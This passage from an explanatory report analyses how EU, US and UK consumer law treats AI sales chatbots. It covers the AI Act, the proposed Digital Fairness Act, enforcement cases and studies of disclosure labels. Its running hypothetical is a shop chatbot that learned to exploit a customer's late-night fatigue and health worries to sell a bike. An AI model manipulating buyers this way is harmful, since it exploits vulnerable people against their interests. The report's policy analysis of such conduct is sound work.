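Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort behaviour in a way reasonably likely to cause significant harm, according to Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*. It also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, under the same conditions about distortion and harm.

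The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the ban applies even without an intention to manipulate. So the sports shop couldn't defend itself simply by saying that the software had found the tactic by trial and error.

Anna's claim would still probably fail. The Commission's guidelines allow "lawful persuasion", which Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) describes as operating within the bounds of transparency and respect for people's autonomy. They also say that personalising advertisements is "not inherently manipulative", according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The guidelines don't bind courts, but they show how regulators are likely to read the law. A court also may not consider an unwanted €1,200 bike a significant harm, and high blood pressure by itself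 is unlikely to count as a disability. The claim would be much stronger if an AI had talked a heavily indebted person into another loan.

Article 50 of the AI Act requires AI systems that talk to people to make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious. The sports shop met this requirement by labelling its chatbot. National authorities and the European Commission began enforcing the Act's transparency rules on 2 August 2026 (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026). Penalties under its rules for high-risk systems remained on hold, according to Fadilpašić's *Celebrating the AI Act delay?* (2026).

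The Commission published its proposal for a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It would repeal the 2005 directive and move its substance into a regulation, which applies directly in all member states (European Commission, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a text. The rules would apply 12 months after entering into force. *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026) cites a timetable under which the whole law would be binding by 2030 at the latest.

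Two changes in the proposal might help somebody like Anna. Article 10 would ban any trader from running an online interface in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that existing EU law has a similar ban, but only for online platforms and with large exceptions. A chat window is plausibly an interface, but it is less clear that choosing among true statements would count as manipulation. The proposal also lists 62 practices that are always unfair, ten of them manipulative designs, according to Dolejš's *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*. These designs include creating an impression of scarcity and presenting a refusal as the wrong choice. The chatbot did neither, since its sale really did end on Sunday.

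The other change is a new definition of vulnerability. The old directive refers to infirmity, age and credulity, while the proposal adds misfortunes or circumstances serious enough to impair a person's judgement. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that vulnerability can come from someone's situation as well as from belonging to a category. The new definition would probably cover a bereaved customer but not one who is tired and has had a worrying letter from her doctor.

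The Commission left out a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, which was the preferred option in its impact assessment and might have fitted Anna's case better. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the article on personalised advertising protects only minors and sensitive data, such as information about health. That could still matter to Anna, because the chatbot used what she had said about her blood pressure. But she would have to show that its suggestion was a targeted advertisement based on profiling, which is harder to argue about a reply in a chat she started than about a banner.

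### American and British law

The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive and unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their decision. When a seller targets a group, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand the message. Half-truths can be deceptive, so Anna would again point to the customers who gave up, and her argument would face the same difficulty.

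A practice can be unfair without creating a false impression. The FTC has to prove that the practice causes substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid it, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. A small loss to a very large number of people can be substantial. Avoidability is harder to prove, because Anna could have waited until morning. The FTC would have to argue that people can't reasonably avoid a tactic when they don't know the seller is using it. This is a decent argument, but it would be new in a case where the seller's statements were true. Anna couldn't make it herself, because only the FTC can enforce the Act, but many states have similar laws that let consumers sue.

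Anna would have a much easier case if the AI had telephoned her. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act generally bans calls to mobile phones with an artificial or prerecorded voice unless the person has agreed to them. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. Anna would have to show only that she got the call and hadn't agreed to it, whatever the AI said. The ruling became less secure in 2025, when the Supreme Court decided that district courts need not follow the agency's reading of the Act.

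California's bot law is very narrow. It applies when someone uses a bot online to sell something and intends to mislead a person about its being a bot, in order to deceive them about the content of the conversation. A seller who clearly labels the bot is not liable under this law.

Britain's 2024 Act keeps the structure of the EU directive that Britain adopted as a member state, including the average-consumer test. But it says that people can be vulnerable because of their health or circumstances, and doesn't require a misfortune that impairs their judgement. Anna could argue that the shop targeted people who were worried about their health, and that a court should ask how the average member of that group would react. She probably has a better chance under this Act than under the other two systems, but she would still need to show that the pitch was misleading, aggressive or contrary to professional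 diligence.

The Act's larger change is that the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can now decide that a company has broken consumer law and fine it without going to court.

### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

Regulators have mostly acted against older sales tactics. In July 2025 France's consumer authority fined the fashion retailer Shein €40 million over misleading discounts. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle an FTC case about signing people up to its Prime subscription without clear consent and making it hard to cancel. In November 2025 the CMA opened its first cases under the new Act, against eight companies including StubHub and Wayfair, over practices such as added fees and time-limited offers. Ireland's consumer authority has brought a series of prosecutions over pricing, according to A&L Goodbody's *Digital Fairness Act*.

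A few cases have involved AI. In August 2025 the FTC sued Air AI, a company that sold conversational software it said could replace human sales representatives. The FTC alleged that Air AI had misled its business customers about earnings and refunds, so the case did not address how the software treated the people it called. Italy's competition authority investigated the Chinese company DeepSeek for not warning users clearly that its chatbot can invent things, and closed the case in January 2026 after the company promised better warnings.

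In August 2026 an American appeals court lifted an early order that Amazon had won against Perplexity's Comet shopping agent. The court held that, under a computer misuse law, the user who directs the agent is the one accessing Amazon's systems, as Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains. If other courts agree, shops will find it harder to use that law to block buyers' agents.

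The retail cases involved prices, designs or terms that a company showed to many people. An official can take a screenshot of a false countdown clock and be fairly sure that other customers saw the same one. But an official who visits the sports shop's website will see only what its chatbot writes to someone with no purchase history, which may be bland. To find out what it wrote to Anna and why, a regulator needs the shop's records.

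### How much disclosure protects buyers

Disclosure is the most common remedy because it is cheap and leaves the decision to the buyer. Its measured effects vary widely. A "Sponsored" label and a warning barely reduced a chatbot's ability to steer book buyers. In 2019 sales calls, however, telling people at the start that the caller was a machine cut purchases by more than 79.7%.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested a third kind of disclosure. They had 1,601 Americans read a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of one of four policies, such as importing cheaper medicines or allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about the author.

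The messages raised support by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. Labeling them as AI-written changed this by 0.1 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0). People had noticed the label, since 94.6% of those who saw it believed that an AI was the author, compared with 31% of those who saw no label. The label made little difference except among older participants, who moved about three points less when they thought the author was an AI than when they thought it was a human expert.

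The interval rules out a large effect in this setting, but it is consistent with the label removing up to about a sixth of the persuasion. That is close to the estimate from the book experiment, so both labels may have a small real effect. The policy experiment's label, "expert AI model", also sounds more trustworthy than plain "AI-generated". Gallegos and colleagues chose topics on which few people had firm opinions and had the AI argue from evidence, which they think may make doubts about the author matter less than usual.

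The three disclosures told people different things. The phone customers learned that they weren't talking to a human, the book buyers learned that someone had an interest in the sale, and the policy readers learned who had written an argument they could judge for themselves. Their situations also differed. People who get an unexpected sales call often want a reason to end it, and these customers did end their calls sooner. The book buyers had agreed to pick a book to keep, and the chatbot was there to help them find one. The policy readers were paid to finish the survey, and nothing depended on whether the message convinced them.

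For a shop's chatbot, the book experiment is the closest comparison. Telling customers that the seller is an AI, as Article 50 requires, may therefore do little for someone like Anna, who knew this from the beginning. She didn't know that the shop had chosen the hour and the health argument because they work on people like her. The most effective disclosure in a text conversation so far was a card that quoted a political chatbot's instructions and halved the chatbot's effect. A similar notice for Anna might say "This assistant is suggesting the bike now because you often buy late at night". Few shops would volunteer such a notice, and nobody has tested how it affects sales.

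Labels can also hurt honest sellers. In another study, reported by The Debrief, disclosing AI involvement made correct information less credible and misinformation more credible. If the same happened in shops, a label would reduce sales for accurate chatbots and help inaccurate ones. Labels can hurt buyers too, since some of the phone customers may have refused a suitable loan just because the caller was a machine.

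### Other remedies and their costs

A cooling-off period lets buyers cancel a purchase without having to prove they were manipulated. EU consumers can already cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. In its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the consumer organisation BEUC says it wants the law to make clear that this right covers all in-app purchases. Britain has a similar right, but the United States has no general one for online shopping.

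A 14-day return period would have been too short to help Anna, who was still riding the bike when it ended. A 60-day period would have helped her, but it would also raise prices. Suppose it increases returns from 5% to 15% of sales, and each returned bike loses €400 in value. Spread over the bikes that customers keep, the cost of returns rises from about €21 to €71 per bike, so careful buyers would pay roughly €50 more to protect impulsive ones. The longer period would also give the shop a reason to stop selling bikes to people who won't use them, and few other remedies change the seller's incentives so directly.

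A less burdensome version of the same idea is possible for subscriptions. Under the Digital Fairness Act, a free trial would become a paid contract only if the customer expressly confirmed at the end of the trial, long after the sales conversation. Christoph Busch, a law professor at Osnabrück, welcomes this but warns that the rule would not cover trials that cost a symbolic amount, such as one euro (Busch and colleagues). ECC-Net, a network that advises consumers, wants customers to be able to cancel any online subscription in two or three clicks.

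Access to conversation logs would make most of the other rules easier to enforce. Salvi and colleagues note that these systems are hard to audit without access to their objectives and constraints as well as their logs. Anna's transcript looks innocent, so a regulator would also need the chatbot's instructions, the data it had about her and the way it chose between possible replies. The main drawback is the loss of privacy, since shops would have to keep sensitive conversations for longer and show some of them to officials. Shops would also worry about trade secrets. Limiting access to regulators, and to a random sample of conversations with the names removed, would reduce both problems.

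A duty of loyalty would oblige an AI to put the buyer's interests first. Such a duty makes little sense for a shop's sales chatbot, because its job is to sell the shop's products, and a human sales assistant has no such duty either. The duty suits an agent that buys on someone's behalf. Article 26 of the Digital Fairness Act would let consumers choose whether such an agent must ask before every purchase, before some purchases or never. But if the agent's provider is paid for proposing a deal, or has any other conflict of interest involving the merchant, the agent would have to disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, whatever setting the consumer chose. Legal 500 describes the rule as a duty of loyalty written as a product specification.

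The rule would give an advantage to agents funded by subscriptions, because they could complete a purchase alone while agents funded by commission would have to ask for confirmation. People who can't afford a subscription would see most of these requests, and they may soon approve them without reading. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, warns that one of the proposal's rules could become the new cookie banner. Article 26 also leaves out financial services, where a conflict of interest can cost a buyer the most.

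Lawmakers could instead limit what companies optimise for. A strict version would ban training or testing an AI to increase sales. This would be very hard to justify, because the tests that identify Anna's weak moment also identify the clearest way to explain a washing machine. A narrower version would ban certain inputs, such as signs of distress or health worries mentioned in an earlier chat, but still let the shop learn which facts help customers most. However, software can often infer the banned information from other data. For example, late-night browsing may indicate that a customer is having a bad week about as reliably as the customer saying so.

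Outcome audits avoid the need to decide which tactics are manipulative. A large seller would randomly give some customers a plain version of its chatbot, then compare returns, cancellations and regret a few months later. If 15% of buyers regretted their purchase after using the persuasive version and 10% did after using the plain one, a test with about 680 buyers in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A big retailer could find that many buyers in days, but a village shop never could, so the duty would have to start above a certain size. Regret is also an imperfect measure, because people regret bad luck as well as bad advice, and many won't answer a survey. Auditors would have to run or check the test, since the seller has an obvious interest in the result.

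Special protection for vulnerable buyers directs help to the people who need it most, but sellers have to know who they are. Under the Digital Fairness Act, the limits on personalised prices would apply only if the trader knew "with reasonable certainty" that a customer was a minor or vulnerable, and traders would not have to collect extra data to find out. That protects privacy, but it gives companies a reason to avoid identifying vulnerable customers. Requiring companies to identify them would produce a list of the most easily influenced customers, which a dishonest seller could exploit. Some companies might also refuse to serve people on the list.

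### The case against new rules

The technology industry argues that existing law is enough. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, says the EU should enforce its current rules better before adding more (Peters, 2026, *Upcoming Digital Fairness Act Risks Duplicating Existing EU Rules, New Explainer Warns*). The law firm A&L Goodbody likewise observes that the latest consumer rules are still settling in. The argument is partly self-interested, but the enforcement cases support it. Existing law was enough to fine Shein and make Amazon pay, and general bans on misleading and aggressive selling apply to an AI without rewording.

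Busch disagrees that the new law duplicates the old. He says the proposal covers exactly the subjects that the Digital Services Act and the AI Act leave out, including AI agents that buy things. He seems to be right about agents, since the 2005 directive assumes that a person decides what to buy. The industry's argument is stronger for chatbots that sell.

Nobody has yet shown that AI sellers harm consumers, which is a better objection than duplication. In the field experiments, AI sold about as well as ordinary chat staff, and at the online retailer that measured returns, customers who used a chatbot didn't send back more products. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) cites the Commission's impact assessment, which estimates that the Digital Fairness Act could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer losses a year, including wasted time. That is about €30 for each person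 in the EU, but it covers the whole proposal, from influencer marketing to subscriptions, so it is very weak evidence of harm from AI sellers.

A strict rule could also ban good advice. A helpful sales assistant remembers that a customer has a bad back and mentions a chair that would suit them. The same technique sold Anna her bike, and she would be grateful for it if she had kept riding. A rule strict enough for her claim to succeed would make many shops go back to showing every customer the same products.

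Domínguez de Olazábal, of the campaign group European Digital Rights, has the opposite complaint, that the proposal leaves too much to users. This criticism has some force for AI selling, because settings, labels and confirmation requests all depend on the buyer's attention just when a skilled seller is trying to direct it elsewhere.

The lack of evidence is a good reason to hold back on broad bans, but not to oppose logs and outcome audits for the largest sellers. Companies that test sales pitches on millions of customers may already know how many of those customers regret buying, but regulators don't. Without access to the companies' records, regulators will have to wait for complaints from people who, like Anna, can't know why the chatbot mentioned the bike.
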